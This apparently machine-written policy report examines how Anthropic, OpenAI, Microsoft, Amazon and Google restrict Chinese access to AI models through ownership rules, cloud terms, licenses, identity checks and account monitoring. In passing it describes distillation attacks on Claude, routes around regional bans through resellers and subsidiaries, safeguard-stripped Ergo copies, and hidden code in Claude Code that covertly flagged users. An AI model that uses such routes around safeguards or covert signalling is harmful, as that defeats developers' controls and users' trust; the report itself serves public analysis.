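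Suppose two unrelated Chinese firms each own 30 percent of the Singapore firm, and its local founder owns the rest. Neither Chinese firm has a majority alone, but together they own 60 percent. Anthropic's wording supports adding the stakes, because it refers to ownership by "companies", in the plural, and to control from a jurisdiction rather than by a single owner. The legal argument also supports adding them, since the Chinese state could give both firms the same order. But the plural may just be ordinary drafting, and two rival shareholders who vote against each other control very little. The firm is probably excluded, though Anthropic could defend either decision.

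If individuals hold the majority, whether the firm is shut out depends on which version of the rule applies and where the individuals live. If three entrepreneurs in Beijing own 60 percent of the Singapore firm, the 50 percent sentence of 2025 does not cover them, because they are not companies, but the general sentence about control probably does. The current policy covers them. Many Chinese founders, however, have moved abroad. If the three have moved to Singapore and kept their Chinese passports, they are no longer in an unsupported region, and Anthropic should accept their company unless it counts people "from" China as well as people in it.

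The US Treasury has publicly answered most of the same questions for its sanctions. When it puts a person or company on its main sanctions list, Americans must freeze the listed party's property and may not deal with that party. Under guidance from 2014, these restrictions extend automatically to any entity in which one or more sanctioned owners together hold, directly or indirectly, at least 50 percent. The Treasury does not multiply stakes along a chain of companies. If a sanctioned person owns half of one company, and that company owns half of another, the restrictions apply to both, although multiplying would give the person only a 25 percent stake in the second.

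The table below applies the two rules to each case. The Treasury column assumes that the Chinese owners are under sanctions, though most Chinese companies are not.

| Ownership of the Singapore firm | Multiplied or combined share | Anthropic's rule | Treasury's 50 percent rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Beijing firm has 60% of a holding company that has 70% | 42% | Excluded, through control | Blocked |
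| Two Chinese firms have 30% each | 60% | Probably excluded | Blocked |
| Individuals in Beijing have 60% | 60% | Excluded under the current policy | Blocked |
| Chinese citizens living in Singapore have 60% | 60% | Unclear, probably allowed | Blocked |
| A Beijing firm and an American firm have 50% each | 50% | Depends on who controls it | Blocked |
| A Beijing firm has 20% directly, and 45% of a holding company that has the other 80% | 56% | Unclear | Not blocked |

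In the last case multiplication gives the stricter result, because it puts the Beijing firm's interest at 20 percent plus 0.45 × 80 percent, or 56 percent. Under the Treasury's method only the direct 20 percent counts, because the Beijing firm doesn't own a majority of the holding company. A customer near the ownership threshold can therefore pass or fail under either method, depending on how its ownership is structured.

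The two rules also differ on control. The Treasury's rule is based only on ownership, although the Treasury advises caution with companies that a sanctioned person controls through a minority stake. Under Anthropic's rule, control is enough to exclude a company. This makes the rule harder to evade by cutting a stake to 49 percent, but also harder for an honest company to apply to itself. Anthropic could remove most of the doubt by adopting the Treasury's method for adding up stakes and tracing chains of ownership, which banks and law firms already know how to use, and keeping its own control test as a backstop.

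### Nationality

None of Anthropic's published eligibility tests depends on citizenship, so a Chinese citizen who lives in a supported country and works for a company without Chinese control is eligible.

Some users say it has not worked that way. EconoTimes reported in November 2026 that one subscriber's Chinese passport had passed Anthropic's identity check, but the company later withdrew access. Another said Anthropic had approved him on 31 October, reviewed him again on 12 November and closed the account. Other people with Chinese passports went through the checks and kept using Claude. Two weeks earlier, Meduza reported similar complaints from holders of Russian passports.

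The mixed results fit better with inconsistency, or with a process that treats a passport as one of several signs that a person may be in China, than with a refusal of all Chinese citizens. Under such a refusal, the last group should not exist. Users who lose an account often don't know why, and they have a reason not to mention a VPN or shared login. Anthropic had not released any totals by 12 November, so nobody outside the company can compare how often it closes the accounts of Chinese citizens and of other people in the same places.

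The clearest nationality test came from the US government's June 2026 directive on Anthropic's latest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (Stanciuc, 2026), Anthropic responded by disabling both models for everyone and called the order disproportionate. A developer can know where its users are without knowing their citizenship, and it can't check millions of people overnight. Despite its strict ownership rule, Anthropic was evidently not set up to sort customers by citizenship.

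### What the model is used for

The version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* that took effect on 12 November applies to everyone who sends a request to Claude, including through another company's product. Several of its prohibitions match the reasons Anthropic gave for excluding Chinese-owned companies. The policy bars using Claude to develop weapons or write targeting software for them, track people without consent, or pick out material for a government to censor. It also bars training a model on Claude's outputs without permission and reselling access through unauthorized channels.

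The new version also combines rules on deceptive campaigns that had appeared in separate sections on elections, fraud, privacy and disinformation. Anthropic said it had caught state media outlets, propaganda offices and commercial firms using Claude to run fake accounts and invented news sites. The policy now explicitly forbids planting misleading material for search engines and AI systems to pick up. It also adds a ban on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" toward Anthropic's models.

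These rules apply equally to American and Chinese companies. However, Anthropic may agree to different restrictions with "certain governmental customers" if it considers the safeguards adequate. The policy does not name the eligible countries, but the Chinese government cannot qualify while China remains unsupported.

The use policy also bars users from giving others access to Claude in violation of the Supported Regions Policy. "Others" includes the end users of a product, so the location and ownership tests apply to them too. A French company that builds a translation service on Claude has to keep out people in Shenzhen and also, on the face of it, the Paris subsidiary of a Shenzhen company. A small firm that knows its customers only by an email address would find this hard to do.

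Anthropic's best argument for having an ownership rule as well as use rules is that use rules only work when it can detect violations. Distillation may show up as a flood of systematic questions, but an engineer's request for help with a navigation program looks the same whether the program ends up in a delivery drone or a military one. Under the ownership rule, Anthropic avoids this problem by treating every customer under Chinese control as a risk, so it refuses many companies that would never have broken the use rules.

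### Sales to Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent in Singapore

OpenAI and Google, by contrast, have supplied Singapore units of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. The Financial Times reported this in July 2026 (summarized by Constantin), and both companies confirmed it. All three parent companies were on the 1260H list, and Alibaba was by then challenging its listing in court as "arbitrary and capricious".

The sales were legal and consistent with the sellers' published lists, which include Singapore and do not mention ownership. Anthropic's list also includes Singapore, but its ownership rule overrides the list. Each of the three units has a parent in China, so Anthropic would have to refuse them all without needing the arithmetic above.

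OpenAI told the Financial Times that it blocks direct access from mainland China but allows certain Chinese-owned companies to use its tools in places where it can enforce its safeguards and watch for misuse. It added that "we don't think nationality alone should decide access", evidently referring to the nationality of the company rather than its staff. The word "certain" suggests that OpenAI turns some Chinese-owned companies away, but its country lists don't include criteria for deciding which.

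Google gave a shorter explanation, saying that its services are available in Hong Kong and Singapore and that its terms forbid distillation. The News International adds in its summary that skilled actors get around geographic limits anyway. This may mean that strict limits are futile, or that developers should check more than geography.

There is a reasonable case for what OpenAI and Google did. Alibaba's Singapore unit has its own customers and staff, and a customer with a contract, a billing address and a known name is easier to monitor than one hidden behind an unofficial reseller. If the developers refused such units, some of the same people might turn to the resellers. But OpenAI can enforce its safeguards in Singapore only on what happens there, and the unit can easily send the model's answers to Alibaba's headquarters in Hangzhou.

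The same summary reports that "the organisation", apparently OpenAI, had suspended API access for users affiliated with Alibaba after detecting possible distillation. This fits the approach OpenAI described, in which it monitors known customers and cuts off those who act suspiciously. However, the users had already collected the answers that raised the suspicion. Under an ownership rule, the company would have refused them at the start if they had disclosed their affiliation.

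## Do the limits still apply when a model is sold through a cloud or downloaded?

A developer's control depends mainly on who runs the model and who deals with the customer. The developer can apply its country list or ownership rule most easily to customers who come to it directly. But many rent the model from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, or use it inside another company's product without knowing which model it is. People who download an open-weight model don't need an account with anyone.

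| How the customer gets the model | Who runs it | Who can refuse the customer | Can the developer withdraw access later? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's app or API | The developer | The developer | Yes |
| Cloud platform | The cloud company or the developer | Either, depending on their contract | Usually, sometimes only through the cloud company |
| Product that contains the model | The developer or a cloud company | The product's maker | Yes, but perhaps only by cutting off the whole product |
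| Downloaded weights | Whoever has a copy | Nobody, once a copy is in circulation | No, though it can sue over a broken license |

### OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud

OpenAI's stricter blocking of July 2024 did not extend to Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft had its own right to sell OpenAI's models. It kept serving "eligible customers" in China using models hosted outside the country, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Won't Follow OpenAI in Blocking China's Access to AI Models*. Microsoft also kept serving customers in Hong Kong and said that OpenAI, as an independent company, "makes its own decisions", according to South China Morning Post's *Microsoft maintains AI services in Hong Kong*.

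Microsoft also sought the customers OpenAI was turning away. *OpenAI Blocks China and Elsewhere* recounts that Microsoft posted a guide on WeChat for moving from OpenAI's API to the equivalent service from 21Vianet, Microsoft's Chinese partner. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft Azure China offers Chinese businesses a loophole to OpenAI’s departure* called this a loophole. A Chinese business that qualified for Azure could keep using the same models by paying Microsoft instead of OpenAI.

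Individual developers lost this option within months. Yicai Global's *Microsoft to Stop Azure OpenAI Service for Individual Developers in China* reports that Microsoft emailed them in October 2024 to say it would end their access on the 21st because of regulatory requirements, though businesses could continue. One developer told Yicai that Microsoft's sales staff had given assurances in June that the service would face no regulatory obstacles. Feng's *Microsoft closes Azure subscription for individuals to access OpenAI in mainland China* describes the requirements as local, which suggests Chinese rules rather than American ones or OpenAI's. China's Interim Measures exempt non-public use, which would explain why Microsoft kept its business customers, though Microsoft did not give this explanation.

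It is not confirmed whether businesses in mainland China can still buy OpenAI's models through Azure in December 2026. But the 2024 episode shows that a developer's limit can apply only to its own website if its contract with a cloud company lets the cloud company choose the customers.

### Does Anthropic's ownership rule carry over?

Anthropic has kept more control over Claude. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, rents out models through a service called Bedrock. AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* specifies that Anthropic itself is the seller of Claude there. Customers accept Anthropic's commercial terms, including the Supported Regions Policy, so the ownership rule applies on Bedrock too.

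Whether the ownership rule applies to Bedrock customers could be disputed. The Bedrock terms are dated 18 August 2025, about two weeks before Anthropic announced the rule, and they describe the policy only as one about "countries and regions". But they refer to the regions Anthropic "currently" supports, and they allow Anthropic to change the terms with 30 days' notice. They also require customers to help verify their identity, and they allow Anthropic to suspend a customer it reasonably believes has broken the policy.

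Amazon itself sells Alibaba's Qwen models on the same platform, so an American company can buy access to them there even though Alibaba is not allowed to buy access to Claude.

Microsoft also holds Claude customers to Anthropic's terms, including the Supported Regions Policy. As of June 2026, they needed an enterprise subscription and a billing account in a country where Anthropic sells its models, a stricter location test than Microsoft applied to OpenAI's models in 2024. Customers enter their legal name, country and industry in Microsoft's setup kit for Claude, but not who owns them. A Chinese group's subsidiary in Singapore could give these details truthfully and still be ineligible, and Anthropic would find out only by looking up its owners. Anthropic is well placed to notice suspicious use, however, because it processes the data and runs the model on computers that Microsoft provides.

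Google Cloud is the least clear of the three. It offers one Claude service managed by Anthropic and another managed by Google. In the Google-managed service, Google runs the model, bills the customer and sets the rules for handling data, according to Anthropic's *Claude Models on Google Cloud (Google managed)*. Anthropic's terms for Google's platform (Anthropic, 2024) restricted customers and their users to supported countries. They did not mention customers' owners, since the ownership rule came 18 months later, and it is not confirmed whether the current terms do. Anthropic probably intends the ownership rule to cover every platform.

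Under those 2024 terms, Anthropic could require Google to suspend a customer, but it could see only usage data, such as the volume of requests, and not the customer's prompts or Claude's answers. A surge in requests might look suspicious, but Anthropic couldn't tell from the volume whether the customer was copying Claude or translating a large archive. For the Google-managed service, Anthropic recommends that customers keep at least 30 days of logs to help investigate misuse. This helps an honest company whose account has been stolen, but does little about a customer that is itself breaking the rules. Anthropic's limited visibility matters because Chinese firms have reportedly gained access to Claude through cloud services.

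### Phones and cars

When a manufacturer builds a model into a phone or car, the developer sells access to the manufacturer, which sells the device to its own customers. The developer may see only one large account. It can write its country list into the contract, but it relies on the manufacturer to apply the list to each buyer.

In mainland China, manufacturers mostly avoid the problem by using Chinese models. An assistant that anyone can use by buying a phone is a service to the public under the Interim Measures, so its provider must meet all the duties they impose on such services. In November 2024 a senior official at China's internet regulator told the Financial Times that foreign companies would face a long and difficult approval process unless they worked with local partners.

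Apple, for example, has let its Siri assistant pass questions to ChatGPT outside China since December 2024. For iPhones sold in China, it turned instead to Alibaba, whose chairman, Joe Tsai, confirmed the partnership in February 2025. Having a Chinese partner did not guarantee quick approval, and the Financial Times reported that June that the regulator was still holding up the two companies' application.

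Tesla is an even clearer case, because its chief executive, Elon Musk, also runs the American AI developer xAI. Tesla put xAI's model, Grok, into its American cars in 2025. That August, its Chinese website named two Chinese models for the voice assistant in China, ByteDance's Doubao for commands such as setting a destination and DeepSeek for conversation. Tesla had little reason to fear that xAI would refuse to supply it. Chinese regulation more likely explains the choice, perhaps along with better Chinese speech and local services.

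The developers' limits currently make little practical difference for consumer devices in mainland China. Even if OpenAI added China to its list of supported countries, Apple would still need a model that Chinese regulators had approved.

### What a license can do

Geoblocking and account bans work by refusing requests, so they cannot stop someone from running a downloaded model, because that person sends the developer no requests. The developer can block Chinese internet addresses from downloading the file from its own site, but the file contains the whole model, and anyone elsewhere who has it can pass on a perfect copy. If the developer later learns that someone it meant to exclude has a copy, it cannot disable that copy.

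Once a model has been downloaded, the only remaining limit is the license, the legal permission to use it. A license can exclude places, as Meta did with the European Union for some Llama 4 models, so a developer could exclude mainland China or Chinese-owned companies. The exclusion would probably influence a Chinese carmaker that sells in Germany and could be sued there, but not a military laboratory, which doesn't face that risk.

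Licenses are easier to enforce against cloud companies that rent out open models, because these companies are few and operate in public. Licenses can also apply to the companies' customers. Under Microsoft's *Model specific terms*, Meta may enforce Llama's conditions, including the 700-million-user limit, directly against Azure customers who got the model from Microsoft.

### The Llama case

The best-known example of Chinese military researchers using an American open-weight model dates from 2024. That November, Reuters reported on a paper published in June by six researchers from three Chinese institutions, two of which are part of the Academy of Military Science, the People's Liberation Army's main research body. The researchers had further trained Llama 13B, an early Meta model, to make ChatBIT, a chatbot for gathering intelligence and supporting operational decisions. They reported that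 ChatBIT outperformed some models that were roughly 90 percent as capable as GPT-4, but Reuters could not confirm the chatbot's capabilities.

Meta's license already prohibited military use, and Molly Montgomery, a policy director at Meta, told Reuters that any use by the Chinese military was unauthorized. But Meta had no account to close and could not recall the model. The company also argued that the case hardly mattered, because the model was a single outdated version and China was investing more than a trillion dollars in AI. Joelle Pineau, who led AI research at Meta, noted that the researchers had used only 100,000 records of military dialogue, which she called "a drop in the ocean" compared with the data that goes into most models.

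Pineau was right that this was a small project, and the paper doesn't show that any military unit used ChatBIT. But the breach of the license is about as clear as such cases get, because the researchers belonged to a foreign military and described a military use in print. The ban made no visible difference. Within days of the report, Meta announced an exception to the same ban that would let US defense agencies and their contractors use Llama, although China's military could still use the model in practice.

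### What OpenAI and Amazon say about China

In August 2025, OpenAI published two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first in more than five years. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI's AI models to be available on Amazon's AWS for first time* reported that Amazon offered them to its cloud customers immediately. OpenAI released the models under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source license that grants permanent, worldwide permission. In a short usage policy, OpenAI asks users to obey applicable law. Neither document excludes China, so a company there that is not allowed to open an OpenAI account still has OpenAI's permission to run, modify and sell gpt-oss. Altman said he was excited for the world to build on AI made in the United States and based on democratic values, and he did not exclude the countries where OpenAI doesn't offer its services.

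Amazon released Ergo, an open-weight model for programming, on 1 December 2026. Hindustan Times' *Amazon unveils its own open-weight AI model Ergo, faster chip* (2026) presented it as a rival to Chinese models. In *Amazon Ergo*, Cornelißen (2026) examined the license and its use policy in detail and reported no restriction on Chinese users or Chinese-owned companies. Anyone may use the model commercially, change it, share it or sell it, as long as each copy includes the license. The license doesn't settle whether people may train other models on Ergo's answers. The day after the release, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, announced Ergo in Chinese with a Beijing dateline (*亚马逊云科技推出前沿开放权重模型Amazon Ergo*, 2026). Although this is ordinary marketing, it suggests that Amazon was not trying to keep the model out of China.

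One condition could still affect large Chinese companies. A business that offers Ergo to others through an API needs a separate contract with Amazon if its total revenue, including affiliates, exceeds $20 million in twelve months. Alibaba's cloud revenue is far above that, so Amazon could refuse to let it sell access to Ergo, although Alibaba could still use the model internally. Amazon presumably wrote the condition to protect its own cloud sales, since it also applies to Google.

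The use policy also forbids deliberately bypassing Ergo's safeguards. Cornelißen noted that versions with the safeguards bypassed were already circulating on Hugging Face by 2 December.

Hardware may limit Ergo's spread more than the license does. The smallest official version is 626 gigabytes and needs at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips or four of its newer GB300s. Because of US chip controls, some Chinese companies that have permission to run Ergo may lack the equipment. The hardware limit doesn't apply to gpt-oss, because OpenAI designed even the larger model to fit on a single data-center chip.

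### Can a developer close its API to China and publish weights?

OpenAI and Google each publish the weights of some models while keeping others off sale in mainland China. Google, for example, publishes Gemma but does not sell Gemini there. Anthropic publishes no weights, so Claude cannot be downloaded.

The two policies arguably conflict because someone who downloads the weights, unlike an API customer, can retrain the model, remove its safeguards and use it for anything without being seen. If the danger is that Chinese law could force a company to help the military, giving that company the weights is riskier than giving it API access. Amodei made part of this argument in July 2026, when he wrote that it is "difficult to apply guardrails" to open-weight models or monitor their use, according to *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models* (2026). He said that both open and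 closed models should have to pass safety tests before release, but he did not call for a ban.

The conflict is clear in the gpt-oss release, which gave Chinese companies free access to something close to a product OpenAI refused to sell them. OpenAI said the larger gpt-oss model nearly matched o4-mini on its main reasoning tests. It had launched o4-mini, a closed model, less than four months earlier.

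The best defense of these releases is that they should be judged by how much they add to what Chinese companies already have. Before publishing gpt-oss, OpenAI trained a version to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. It concluded that this version would advance the abilities of existing open models only slightly, if at all, and several of the models it used for comparison were Chinese. Amazon could make a similar argument about Ergo. On an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that Cornelißen cites, Ergo scores 38 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 47, so a Chinese company that wants the strongest model it can download has little reason to choose Amazon's. The API limit still covers the best closed models, which neither OpenAI nor Amazon offers for download.

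Supporters add that American open models keep people elsewhere from depending on Chinese ones. In July 2026, after Moonshot's Kimi K3 proved to rival Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, dozens of technology companies signed a letter against restricting open weights, warning that restrictions could drive more users to Chinese systems (Chow, 2026, *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models*). OpenAI supported the letter, and Amazon's cloud business signed a few days later with some reservations. Amodei agreed with much of the letter, but Capital Brief's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei denies call to ban open weight models* quotes him rejecting its claim that wide access "necessarily helps defenders more" than attackers.

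The defense works if the API limit is meant to keep the most capable models from Chinese competitors and the Chinese state, but not if it is meant to avoid helping Chinese-controlled companies at all, which is closer to Anthropic's position. OpenAI's country list doesn't commit the company to either purpose. Relying on the comparison with Chinese models also creates a difficulty, because as those models get closer to the best American ones, a developer does less harm by publishing weights but also achieves less by closing its API.

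## How do the companies enforce their limits?

OpenAI and Anthropic check customers when they sign up, when they pay and while they use the models. Each check gives the company a clue, such as the country of a phone number or the name on a passport. Both companies' rules depend on where people are, and Anthropic's also depend on who controls a business. No single check reliably establishes either, so the companies combine several. They sometimes shut out people who have broken no rule.

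### Location, phone and payment

Developers can geoblock using databases that match most internet addresses to a country. But an address only shows which network a request came from, so an employee in Germany whose company routes all its traffic through Chicago will appear to be in Chicago.

To open a Claude account, a customer must also enter a six-digit code that Anthropic texts them. The phone number must come from a supported location and can't be a landline or internet phone number, according to Anthropic's *Verify your phone number*. OpenAI also rejects landlines and internet numbers because it often sees fraud or abuse from them, according to its *Can I use a premium number, landline, Google Voice, or other VoIP*. Neither company mentions China as a reason for checking phones. A mobile number shows where someone took out a phone plan, which may have been years ago. Someone who moved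 from Hong Kong to Manchester and kept their old number would fail Anthropic's check, although they live in a supported country.

OpenAI also rejects payment methods from unsupported places. But a card from a Singapore bank doesn't show who owns the business that pays with it, and free accounts don't require a card.

OpenAI publishes steps for clearing the error if travelers are still locked out after they return home. Those who still can't log in and want to cancel a subscription have to contact support, so they may keep paying for an account they can't use.

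### OpenAI's block of July 2024

OpenAI enforced its country list unevenly at first. In April 2023, some Chinese users reported that it had banned their accounts, according to Caixin Global. Yet a year later, many people in China were still using its models. Heise's *OpenAI warns Chinese*, citing the South China Morning Post, reported that these users included companies that ran services for others using OpenAI's API.

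In June 2024, OpenAI warned users in mainland China and Hong Kong that from 9 July it would block API traffic from countries and territories not on its supported list. The block also applied to Russia, Iran and North Korea, though heise could not establish whether users there had received the warning too.

OpenAI kept the same list of countries but began enforcing it by blocking traffic. This let it refuse individual requests, including those from accounts that had existed for years. A company that only screens new customers has to find and close each account that gets past the screening. A Chinese startup whose product sent requests straight to OpenAI would lose access to the model for all its users at once.

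The block also affected developers outside China. Caixin found developers complaining on OpenAI's forum that it had restricted their API use because of traffic from unsupported areas. A developer in a supported country could evidently have its access restricted because of where its users were.

Blocking traffic does nothing about ownership, so OpenAI could still supply Alibaba's unit in Singapore.

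### Who owns the customer?

Anthropic's rule is harder to enforce because it also excludes Chinese-controlled companies in places where Anthropic does business. *Identity verification on Claude* lists the information Anthropic requests from organizations, which includes their legal name, address and business registration number but not their shareholders. The person completing the check needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie.

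The registration number is still useful because Anthropic can look it up. Singapore's public register names the shareholders of private companies, but Delaware, where many American companies are incorporated, doesn't record them. Even a register that names shareholders may show only the next company in the chain. In the earlier example of a Beijing firm that owns a Singapore firm through a Dutch holding company, a search in Singapore would show the Dutch company, and Anthropic would have to search again in the Netherlands to find the Beijing firm.

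A company's ownership can also change after it passes an ownership check. If a Chinese group buys 60 percent of a customer in May, a check from March no longer shows who owns the company. Anthropic then depends on its contract, which lets it cut off the customer if it learns of the sale.

Anthropic says it is introducing these checks "for a few use cases", so many business customers may never have gone through one. At least one well-known Chinese company got past whatever checks existed. The Financial Times found that Ant, Alibaba's affiliate, had given employees corporate Claude accounts linked to its Singapore entity, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban*.

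### Services that pass access on

All these checks apply to the account holder. If that is a reseller, the developer has to trust it to check everyone else.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) now require a service to get the company's review and approval before it lets other people use OpenAI's models directly. OpenAI published the policies on 21 October, and they took effect on 20 November. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026), the requirement covers model routers, which pass each request to one of several companies' models, and AI gateways, through which businesses manage their use of models. Approved services must apply safeguards that meet OpenAI's standards and investigate suspected misuse.

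An app doesn't need approval just because its features use an OpenAI model. A travel site with an assistant for finding hotels is therefore exempt, but a site that simply sells access to OpenAI's models needs approval. The policy has no test for less clear cases, such as a writing app with a chat window that answers any question.

The rule does not mention China, and OpenAI says its purpose is to keep safeguards consistent wherever people use its models. But it also makes unofficial resellers easier to shut down. OpenAI already prohibited offering access in unlisted places, but to enforce that ban it had to know where a reseller's customers were. Now it can act against a reseller simply for lacking approval. OpenAI still has to find the resellers, and those that ignored its earlier terms are unlikely to apply for approval, so most of the paperwork will probably fall on legitimate services.

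The rule partly brings back an older approach. Until November 2022, OpenAI required developers to register their applications. A few weeks before it released ChatGPT, it dropped the requirement and relied on monitoring instead.

### Identity documents

In April 2026, Anthropic began asking some Claude users to verify their identity. Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID* reported that this applied to free and paid consumer accounts. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification* noted that Anthropic had not specified what would trigger a check.

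The user photographs a physical passport, driver's license or national identity card and may have to take a live selfie. Persona Identities, an outside company, collects the images. Anthropic doesn't accept photocopies, digital IDs or student cards.

A successful check confirms that a real person holds the document, which makes it harder to open thousands of accounts under invented names. It helps less with enforcing the regional rules. A passport shows citizenship, which Anthropic's published rules don't consider, but not where the holder now lives or works. A driver's license is better evidence of residence, but a Chinese student who has just arrived in Toronto may have only a passport. None of the documents shows whether someone else will use the account later.

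Passing the check therefore doesn't mean that Anthropic has found the user eligible. Its help page has a section for people whose accounts the company closed after verification, which fits the complaints from Chinese passport holders who were approved and then lost access.

TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities* reported that some users worried about what would happen to their documents. Anthropic says that Persona stores the images and that Anthropic staff can view them when necessary, for example to review an appeal. It also says that it doesn't train models on the images and shares them only when the law requires it. In one version of its page on identity verification, Anthropic also allows Persona to use the data to improve fraud prevention. According to Gadget Review, Persona makes a template of the user's facial geometry. This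 is biometric data, which the user could not replace like a password if it were stolen.

The check also poses a risk to a Chinese dissident in Berlin, because it links her legal name to an account that may contain political conversations. She has to decide whether to trust two American companies with that information.

### Monitoring accounts

Developers can monitor an account after it is opened. Anthropic looks for signs such as the time zone set on a user's computer and targets services that relay requests through foreign accounts, according to The Free Press Journal. Anthropic told the Financial Times that its detection systems were "continuous" and "evolving" and that it worked with partners to identify and ban accounts.

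Monitoring works best against large operations, because accounts that look ordinary individually may follow a common pattern. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, Anthropic said it had linked one group of accounts to the Chinese lab MiniMax using request metadata and clues about the computers that sent the requests. It then compared the timing of the requests with MiniMax's public product plans. Outsiders can't check the attribution because only Anthropic has the underlying data.

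A single user is much harder to judge, because an engineer in Shenzhen who wants help with a spreadsheet asks the same questions as one in Singapore. Signs of location can also have innocent explanations. For example, a laptop set to Shanghai time may belong to a Danish buyer who recently visited a factory there.

### The hidden code in Claude Code

At the end of June 2026, a Reddit user revealed that Anthropic had been secretly collecting some of these signs. The Decoder's *Hidden code in Claude Code secretly flagged Chinese users* describes what the user found in Claude Code, which runs on programmers' own computers. Since a version released on 2 April, when people connected through an intermediary server, the tool had looked for signs that they were in China, were using a Chinese service to connect or had links to a Chinese AI lab. It reported the result to Anthropic by altering the text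 sent to the model in small ways that users would not notice. Anthropic had disguised the code and left it out of the release notes.

Thariq Shihipar, who works on Claude Code at Anthropic, confirmed the finding on 30 June. He called the feature "an experiment we launched in March" to stop abuse by unauthorized resellers and protect against distillation. He said his team had since introduced stronger measures and had been meaning to remove this one "for a while". Semafor's *Anthropic rolls back China tracking code* (2026) reported the removal on 1 July. The code had by then been in the released product for about three months. It is not publicly known how many people it flagged or whether Anthropic closed any accounts as a result.

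The person who found the code called it "a fundamental violation of user trust". Claude Code can read files and run commands, so its users have to trust Anthropic not to abuse that access. He also argued that skilled attackers could easily get around the check, which would make it least effective against the resellers and labs it was meant for, although a weak signal can still be useful alongside others.

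Anthropic had a reason for secrecy, since people can avoid a detector more easily when they know what it detects. But it could have told users that Claude Code checked for access from unsupported regions without explaining how the check worked.

On 2 July, Alibaba told staff that Claude Code carried "back-door risks" and banned them from using it in the office from 10 July. Shen (2026), in *Alibaba bans staff from using Claude Code over Anthropic spyware concerns*, described the internal notice for the South China Morning Post, which Alibaba owns. Reuters confirmed the ban through its own source, who said employees were being told to use Alibaba's coding platform, Qoder, according to AsiaOne's *Alibaba to ban employees from using Anthropic's coding tool, source says* (2026). Alibaba also ordered staff to delete all Claude models, according to The Information's reporting, cited in The Decoder's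 *Claude Code's complicated China problem involves bans on both sides*. This presumably meant removing Claude from their tools, since Claude's parameters can't be downloaded.

Alibaba's ban stopped its staff from using Claude, which Anthropic's ownership rule already prohibited. Alibaba's security concern was reasonable, because Anthropic, an American company with which it was in dispute, had put hidden code in a tool that could read files belonging to Alibaba's programmers. But the ban also steered staff to Alibaba's own product, and it came only weeks after Anthropic had accused Alibaba of distilling Claude.

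On 8 July, China's industry ministry warned through its vulnerability database that Claude Code could send users' locations and "identity-related identifiers" to remote servers without their consent, according to The Express Tribune's *China issues 'backdoor' security alert over Anthropic's Claude Code* (2026). It told users to uninstall the affected versions or upgrade to a newer one, which would let them keep using the tool. Anthropic replied that people in China were not supposed to be using it at all, according to Chow's *Anthropic hits back after China warns of Claude Code ‘backdoor’ risks* (2026).

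"Backdoor" usually means a hidden way into a computer. Researchers reported code that sent information out, and nothing they published shows that Anthropic used it to take files or control anyone's machine. The word overstates what they found, though users still had good reason to object to undisclosed tracking.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Even an accurate detector can produce more false alarms than correct ones when few people break the rule. Suppose a hypothetical developer has 10 million accounts, and 50,000 of them (0.5 percent) violate its regional limits. A detector that catches 95 percent of the violators and wrongly flags 1 percent of the other accounts would flag 47,500 violators and 99,500 accounts that follow the rules.

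Suppose a developer has 10 million accounts, of which 50,000 break its access rule, and its detector flags 95 percent of violators and 1 percent of legitimate accounts. Of the 147,000 accounts flagged, 47,500 (about 32 percent) belong to violators and 99,500 to legitimate customers. If the developer closes every flagged account, it shuts out about two legitimate customers for each violator.

The next table changes one assumption at a time.

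| Assumption | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 47,500 | 99,500 | 32% |
| Detector catches 99% of violators | 49,500 | 99,500 | 33% |
| Detector wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest | 47,500 | 9,950 | 83% |
| 5% of accounts break the rule | 475,000 | 95,000 | 83% |

A flagged user is much more likely to be a real violator if the check raises fewer false alarms or covers a group in which violations are more common. Catching more of the violators barely changes that likelihood. This is a good reason to ask only selected users for identity documents, provided that the developer selects them well.

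A second check can also reduce the number of honest customers wrongly flagged. If the developer runs another test with the same error rates on the 147,000 flagged accounts, it flags 45,125 violators and only 995 honest customers, so about 98 percent of the remaining flags are correct. But the developer now misses 4,875 violators instead of 2,500.

A second test helps only if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first, and location tests often fail for the same reason. The Danish buyer in Shanghai has a Chinese internet address because she is in China, and her laptop may have switched to Chinese time for the same reason, in which case the second test would repeat the first one's error. Checking company records or talking to the customer would be more useful, but both take staff time.

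### Suspension and appeal

Anthropic can close an account that it decides has broken its rules. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* lists opening an account from an unsupported location as one of the grounds. Closing an account prevents further use of it, but Anthropic can't take back the answers the customer has already received.

Anthropic and OpenAI both accept appeals, and each reviews its own decisions. A user banned by Anthropic can appeal through a form, which requires logging in to the banned account. Anthropic's safety staff review the case, and the company warns that replies are taking longer than usual. In *Why did I receive a warning about my account?*, OpenAI asks users for their account details and an explanation of how they have been using the service.

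Appeals can correct mistakes only if the company has enough people to read them. In the example above, if a tenth of the 99,500 wrongly flagged customers appealed and each case took ten minutes, the reviews would take about 1,660 hours, or most of a year's work for one person. A customer who lost access to a chatbot might tolerate the wait, but a small business that had built its product on the API might lose its own customers before its appeal was reviewed.

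A user wrongly flagged for her location could show where she lives with a lease or a pay slip, but the company may not have told her that location was the problem.

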